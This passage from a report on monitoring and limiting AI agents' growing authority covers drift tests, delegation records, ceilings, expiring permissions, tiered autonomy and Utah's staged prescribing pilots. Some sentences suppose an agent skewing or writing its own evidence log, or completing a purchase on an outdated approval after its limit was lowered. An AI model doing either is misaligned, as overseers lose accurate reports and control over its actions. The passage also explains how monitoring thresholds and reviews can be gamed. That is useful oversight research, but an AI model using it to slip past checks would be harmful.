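One false alarm every six years is no burden for a single signal, but the hours add up across all the company's signals. If each false alarm takes two hours to investigate, the company spends about 17 hours a week on them at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. For the refunds agent, detection takes two weeks longer at the highest threshold than at the middle one, and about six extra refunds go out without approval in each of those weeks. That delay is acceptable for small refunds, but it might not be for an agent that pays salaries.

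These figures assume that weekly results are independent and vary as expected, which may not be true of real data. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM on clinical risk models, and at the middle threshold it detected 40 of the 48 changes that the researchers had introduced. All 27 false alarms came from one of three groups of runs, and seven of the eight misses came from another, so the same threshold was too sensitive for one group and not sensitive enough for the other. The study therefore recommends no default threshold. A company has to decide how many false alarms it can accept and then calibrate the test on its own data.

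Small samples can make other tests almost useless. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than one day on average with 250. Another detector raised almost no alarms throughout, but it also missed almost all the real changes in a separate test.

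Some designs adjust the threshold automatically. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), for example, describes a CUSUM for groups of agents that aims to keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. This saves work, but a threshold that adjusts while authority slowly grows could itself become a moving baseline.

### Who keeps the records

No single party has all the information about an agent's authority. The shop knows who approved each refund, the vendor knows which model and tools the agent used, and the payment company knows what its key allowed. If only the shop holds the combined record, the shop can edit it, so an outside reviewer would want a copy that the shop can't change.

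*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever delegates authority sign each delegation digitally, and that the record of every action include the whole chain of signed delegations, so that later changes to the chain would be noticeable. The agent may do only what every link in the chain allows. If a manager may approve €500, the refunds agent €122 and a second agent €1,000, the second agent can pay only €122 when it works for the refunds agent. These limits apply only to actions that go through the system, and someone with the payment key could bypass it.

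Vendors may not want to reveal their tools to competitors. Zhou describes a type of signature that would let an agent prove a particular fact, such as that it can't pay more than €122, without revealing the rest of its configuration. The check takes only 13.8 milliseconds. But a reviewer who gets answers only to specific questions may never learn about a power they didn't think to ask about. Public summaries of medical devices have a similar weakness, because they leave out technical details to protect companies' intellectual property.

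Logs can also expose customers' messages. Zhou's shared ledger stores hashes instead of the messages, so an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered a record but can't read it. Someone still has to keep the originals to resolve complaints. Approval records raise a different privacy problem because they show how quickly each employee clicks. Team totals would usually be enough to detect authority creep.

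### Gaming the records and the tests

A team that wants to avoid a review can remove a permission the day before the inventory and restore it the day after. Taking inventories on random dates makes this harder, and logging every change makes it harder still. Two agents that share a credential can look like one agent. A team can also defeat a fingerprint by giving the agent a general tool that runs any script, because the tool's code stays the same whatever the script does.

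The easiest way to game a CUSUM is to choose a generous baseline. If the shop measured its 60% during a busy month when staff were approving refunds with little checking, the baseline would already reflect that laxity. A reviewer should ask when the shop set the baseline and who was checking refunds at the time.

Even with a fair baseline, a team can keep its figures just low enough to avoid an alarm, but a sequential test limits how much it gains by doing so. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that, for a related test with a fixed reference rate, the number of excess events before an alarm can grow only roughly with the square root of the monitoring period. Under such a test, a team monitored for four times as long could hide only about twice as many extra unapproved refunds.

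## Limiting and renewing an agent's authority

Detecting growth in an agent's authority helps only if someone then has to decide whether to allow it. Six kinds of rule could force that decision. The table applies one version of each to the shop's refunds agent, whose limit rises by 25% a month from €50 to €728. It assumes the reviewer always approves the increase.

| Rule | Example setting | Effect on the refunds agent |
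|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Only the owner can allow more than €200 | Stops release 7 (€238) |
| Expiry | All permissions lapse six months after the last full review | Stops the agent soon after releases 6 (€191) and 12 (€728) unless someone renews them |
| Cumulative trigger | Review once the limit has doubled since the last review | Stops releases 4, 8 and 12 |
| Advance approval of technical changes only | Tested fixes can go out, but any higher limit needs a decision | Stops the increase in all twelve releases |
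| Tiers based on powers | New review above €100 and again above €500 | Stops releases 4 (€122) and 11 (€582) |
| Staged release | Stages end at €75, €150 and €300, and each needs evidence | Stops releases 2 (€78), 5 (€153) and 9 (€373) |

Changing the settings would change which releases are stopped, and a ceiling of €1,000 would stop none. The rules also differ in who decides, what they cost and how they fail.

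### A ceiling that good results can't raise

An authority ceiling is a limit on an agent's authority that only a new human decision can raise. In Zhang and Zhang's version, a monitor outside the agent's control grants only the part of a requested increase that falls within the ceiling. If the ceiling allows refunds of up to €200 and the agent requests permission to issue refunds of up to €300 and access email, the monitor lets it issue refunds of up to €200 but not access email. Within the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time and can grow if the agent meets conditions the owner set beforehand.

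An agent's good results can't raise the ceiling because the agent may have produced the evidence itself. An agent that has issued 1,000 refunds without a complaint may have avoided the difficult cases, and it may also have written the log. Even an accurate log shows only that the agent handles ordinary refunds well, not that it would resist instructions a fraudster hid in an email. An owner who wants to rely on a limit tighter than the ceiling therefore needs evidence the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluator's test or a new human signature.

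A spending limit takes little effort to impose if the payment company can attach it to the agent's key. It fails when an owner sets it far too high to avoid interruptions, or raises it after checking only the agent's own records.

### Permissions that expire

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. The shop gave its refunds agent access to the supplier database for one stocktake, and an expiry date would have ended that access automatically.

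*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, recommends limiting an agent's permissions to one task and a set time, and checking authorization again before each action. In OWASP's example, a purchasing agent receives approval for a purchase and the user then lowers the spending limit, but the agent completes the purchase with its old approval.

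A permission's time limit should run from the last full review. If every monthly release comes with a new six-month permission, the permission never expires and nobody reviews it.

Renewals can also become routine. A manager who receives 40 expiry notices in one morning may well renew every permission without reading the notices, much as people do with approval prompts. To make this less harmful, the shop could reset the refund limit to €50 unless a reviewer enters a new figure and a reason. If nobody does the review, the agent keeps working and staff handle the larger refunds.

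### A trigger that adds up small changes

A cumulative trigger starts a review when the changes since the last one add up to a set amount, as in the shop's rule about doubling. Small changes don't each need a review, so this takes less work than reviewing every release. But someone has to decide which changes to count, and a rule that covers only the refund limit would miss new access to email.

A similar rule can protect an agent's performance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes one for agents that modify their own instructions, memory or tools. Evaluators freeze each proposed update and test it on cases that nobody used to develop it. The update must improve on the current version in at least one respect and stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version in every ability the owner wants to protect. Permission checks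 are pass or fail, so a high score can't make up for an unauthorised tool. An update that passes gets a limited trial before full release.

If the margin is one percentage point of accuracy, the loss can't exceed one point, however many updates pass, because the reference is fixed. Lonkar also lets developers replace the reference after a separate test, but counts the losses that each replacement allows. If two replacements each allowed one more point, the total loss could reach three points. Akhtyamov's simulated bank software had no such limit, because each version it adopted became the baseline for the next.

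Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent. The guarantees hold only if the test cases resemble the agent's future work, and every update to the agent requires new test cases. A small shop that updated its agent every week could run out of suitable past disputes within months.

### Approving technical changes in advance

Updates often fix faults, so a rule that delays every release also delays repairs. The shop could avoid this with a plan, similar to a PCCP, that approves certain changes in advance but excludes any that widen the agent's authority. Bug fixes, clearer wording and new model versions could go out once they passed agreed tests. A higher limit, a new tool or the removal of an approval step would need a separate decision.

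For the refunds agent, someone would have to separate the 25% increase from the rest of each release, so that the fixes could go out on time while the shop manager considered the increase. This takes some engineering, because companies often release code and settings together. The manager would also have to make twelve decisions a year, which could easily become routine.

The rule fails when a technical change increases an agent's effective authority. For example, a more capable model can do this without any new permission. The agreed tests should therefore cover both the work the agent should do and the actions it must not take.

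### Tiers based on powers

Under this rule, an agent moves to a higher tier when it gains certain powers, whatever its declared purpose. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) applies tiers to individual actions instead of whole systems. One of its examples is a group of agents that prepare hospital patients for discharge.

| Tier | What the agents may do | Example |
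|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act without human review | Read the patient's chart and compare medication lists |
| Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
| Prohibited | Never take the action, whatever their instructions | Sign discharge orders or change standing medication orders |

A written policy covers the boundaries between the tiers, memory, handovers to people, and stop conditions. When the hospital upgrades the model, its team must retest every boundary and the rules for calling in a person, and clinicians must sign off. Better accuracy alone isn't enough to approve the upgrade.

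Arora and colleagues also want teams to justify using an agent. The hospital would have to state in advance how much the agents should improve on the current process, for example by cutting discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. In a second example, a proposed agent for reviewing code offers too little benefit, so they recommend a simpler system.

Arora and colleagues developed this design with two experienced practitioners and illustrated it with two examples, but they have not tested it in a real organisation. They suggest that future research examine whether people would update such policies after incidents.

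Tiers for individual actions can be stricter than tiers for whole agents. Suppose the shop classes refunds of up to €50 as autonomous, those from there up to €200 as advisory, and larger ones as prohibited. Release 1 would move refunds between €50 and €62.50 from advisory to autonomous, so someone would have to change the policy straight away.

Lawmakers could add duties based on an agent's powers to the existing tiers while keeping purpose as the main test. For example, any customer service agent that could pay more than €500 might need a log and a named supervisor. Companies would then have a reason to stay just below the threshold. A shop could set its limit at €499 and let the agent pay several refunds on one order, so the rule should cover totals as well as single payments.

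### Continuous authorization

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, an agent's authority rises and falls with the evidence that supports it, up to a limit that a person sets. Software tracks the evidence, such as test results, and the conditions under which it applies.

An agent's test results can be accurate but become a poor guide to its performance when conditions change. Suppose developers tested a trading agent in a calm market, and the market then crashed. The software could lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or allow it only to make recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The agent could later regain some authority if new evidence supported it.

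An approval can also become outdated while an action waits in a queue. To catch this, the software assigns a new number each time the agent's authority changes. Suppose the software approves a trade under number 41, and the trading limit falls before the trade goes out. The number is now 42, so the trade needs a new approval.

The author built a prototype for a trading agent with a simulated broker. In scripted tests, the prototype blocked unauthorized actions, reduced and later restored authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated trades. These tests show that the mechanism works in those scenarios, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market. The author has designed, but not built, applications in other fields and stronger guarantees against late actions.

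The refunds agent's owner might record that tests covered refunds of up to €100 while staff checked one refund in ten. The software would then stop release 4 because €122 is outside the tested range. It could also lower the limit if staff stopped checking, a change that a rule based only on the refund limit would miss. But someone would have to list that condition in advance, and the software would need accurate figures on how often staff checked. A long list takes time to maintain, and trivial changes might cut the agent's authority unnecessarily.

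### Staged release in Utah

With staged release, an agent gains authority as evidence about its performance accumulates. Utah's two prescribing pilots use this approach. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can relax a rule for a company only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. For both pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

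The terms come mainly from two 2026 documents by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* with two Nolla companies and its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 existing medicines |
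| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Length | 12 months from launch | 12 months from signing, with one possible extension of up to 12 months |
| Changes to the plan | In writing, signed by all parties | In writing, by the Office's director after consulting the Division |

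Reports differ slightly on where Nolla's second stage ends. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, says it ends at the 500th patient, while ASCO AI in Oncology says it covers the next 500 patients.

Both pilots grant authority in stages but set a fixed limit on it. Doctronic's system may renew only medicines on an attached list, and controlled substances are excluded. However well it handles blood pressure tablets, it can't qualify to renew an opioid. Moving through the stages only reduces its need for prior approval.

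### What evidence moves a system forward

Doctronic's agreement lists measures for each stage but sets no pass mark for any of them. The first-stage measures are how often the system approves a renewal, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The second stage adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed.

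The agreement also defines the stages by numbers of patients. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the system must show "consistent safety" in the first stage before the second can begin, so the 251st patient doesn't start the second stage automatically. This standard gives the state room for judgement, but outsiders can't tell what result would be good enough.

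After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the results came from the reviewing physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

If those rates held for 1,000 second-stage patients making one request each, the system would issue about 65 renewals that a physician would have questioned (1,000 × 0.72 × 0.09). Many of these might do little harm. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities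 to deliberate misuse. It did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

The number of patients also limits how much a stage can show about rare errors. If a system makes no serious errors with 250 patients, the Office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%. With 100 patients, that figure is about 3%. Both figures hold for later patients only if those patients resemble the first ones and the system stays the same.

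Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in training and to update its guidelines and safety settings regularly, but the patient count doesn't restart after an update. The system could therefore enter the second stage with a record that comes partly from an earlier version. The state could fix this by requiring a new set of reviewed cases after any major update.

### Whether a system can be moved back

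Doctronic's agreement has no rule for returning a system to an earlier stage. The Office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and the Department of Commerce says the pilot can also be modified. Officials could therefore restore prior approval, but no error rate would require them to. A written rule would help, because by the third stage the company, its patients and the pharmacies will be relying on fast renewals.

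The Nolla agreement makes it hard to expand the pilot informally. It limits the company to the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. On its face, the signature requirement also means the state needs the company's agreement to make the plan stricter, unless it uses other powers.

Doctors objected to the way the state approved the Doctronic pilot. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot. The next day, state officials refused to suspend it because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the design before launch, and they invited the board to examine the results with them.

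Physician review is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it gives little basis for deciding when to start the second. The board could help with that decision as a reviewer without a stake in expansion, since the company wants the pilot to expand and the Office has a duty to foster innovation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026) is more favourable and describes the pilot as a measured step with meaningful safeguards.

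### Official guidance on agents

Utah's agreements bind two companies, while official guidance for agents in general is less specific about renewed approval. A shop that rechecked its agent against the risk criteria in the framework from Singapore's IMDA after each release would notice a higher refund limit or a missing approval step. But the criteria don't specify when, or after how much change, to recheck, so the shop would need to add a rule, such as an expiry date for the approval or a new review once changes add up to a set amount.

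The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agents in 2026. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization*, the NIST paper identifies agents' changing identity and authorization as an emerging problem for standards. A concept paper doesn't require companies to review anything, but a later standard could give auditors and customers something specific to ask for.

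### Costs for small companies

Reviews can favour large companies because some of the work doesn't depend on the number of agents. Suppose it takes 40 hours to prepare test cases and four hours to carry out each review, and every agent needs three reviews a year. In the first year, a company with 100 agents of the same kind would spend 1,240 hours, or about 12 hours per agent, while a shop with one agent would spend 52 hours on it.

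A vendor could reduce this difference by preparing the test cases once for all its customers, though the shop would still have to check that they suited its products and policies. Ceilings and expiry dates are much cheaper because vendors and payment companies can build them in. Arora and colleagues would also match the work to the risk, with only basic limits for low-risk agents. For a shop that pays small refunds, a €200 ceiling and a yearly renewal may be enough.

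### Authority that customers control

A product regulator can require a vendor to sell an agent with a low refund limit, an expiry date and a log. But the shop that buys the agent holds the payment key and decides how carefully staff check refunds, and the regulator may have no power over either.

Utah can oversee these decisions because it regulates who may prescribe medicines. Its agreements therefore cover physicians' reviews as well as the software. The same approach wouldn't work for shop refunds, because no authority licenses people to approve them.

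The payment company could enforce some limits instead, since every refund passes through its system. But it might also block agents to protect its own business. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, use an economic model to compare three ways of deciding whether an agent may use a customer's account:

- If the platform decides, it can block an agent after the customer has paid to set it up, which discourages investment in useful agents.
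- If the customer decides, other people may bear some of the cost when the agent causes harm.
- Under certification, the platform must accept an agent that meets set requirements but can refuse one that doesn't.

The requirements would include clear authorization from the customer, a way to withdraw it, records that others can audit, and limits on how fast the agent acts. Zhang and Xu's simulations favour certification in some settings, but they use assumed values and don't estimate its effect in a real dispute.

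For the refunds agent, certification could rule out a payment key that works for any amount and never expires. The payment company would reject a refund above the certified limit even if the shop had changed the agent's settings. But the company couldn't tell whether an employee had read the refund before approving it, and it couldn't control what the agent did in the shop's own customer database.
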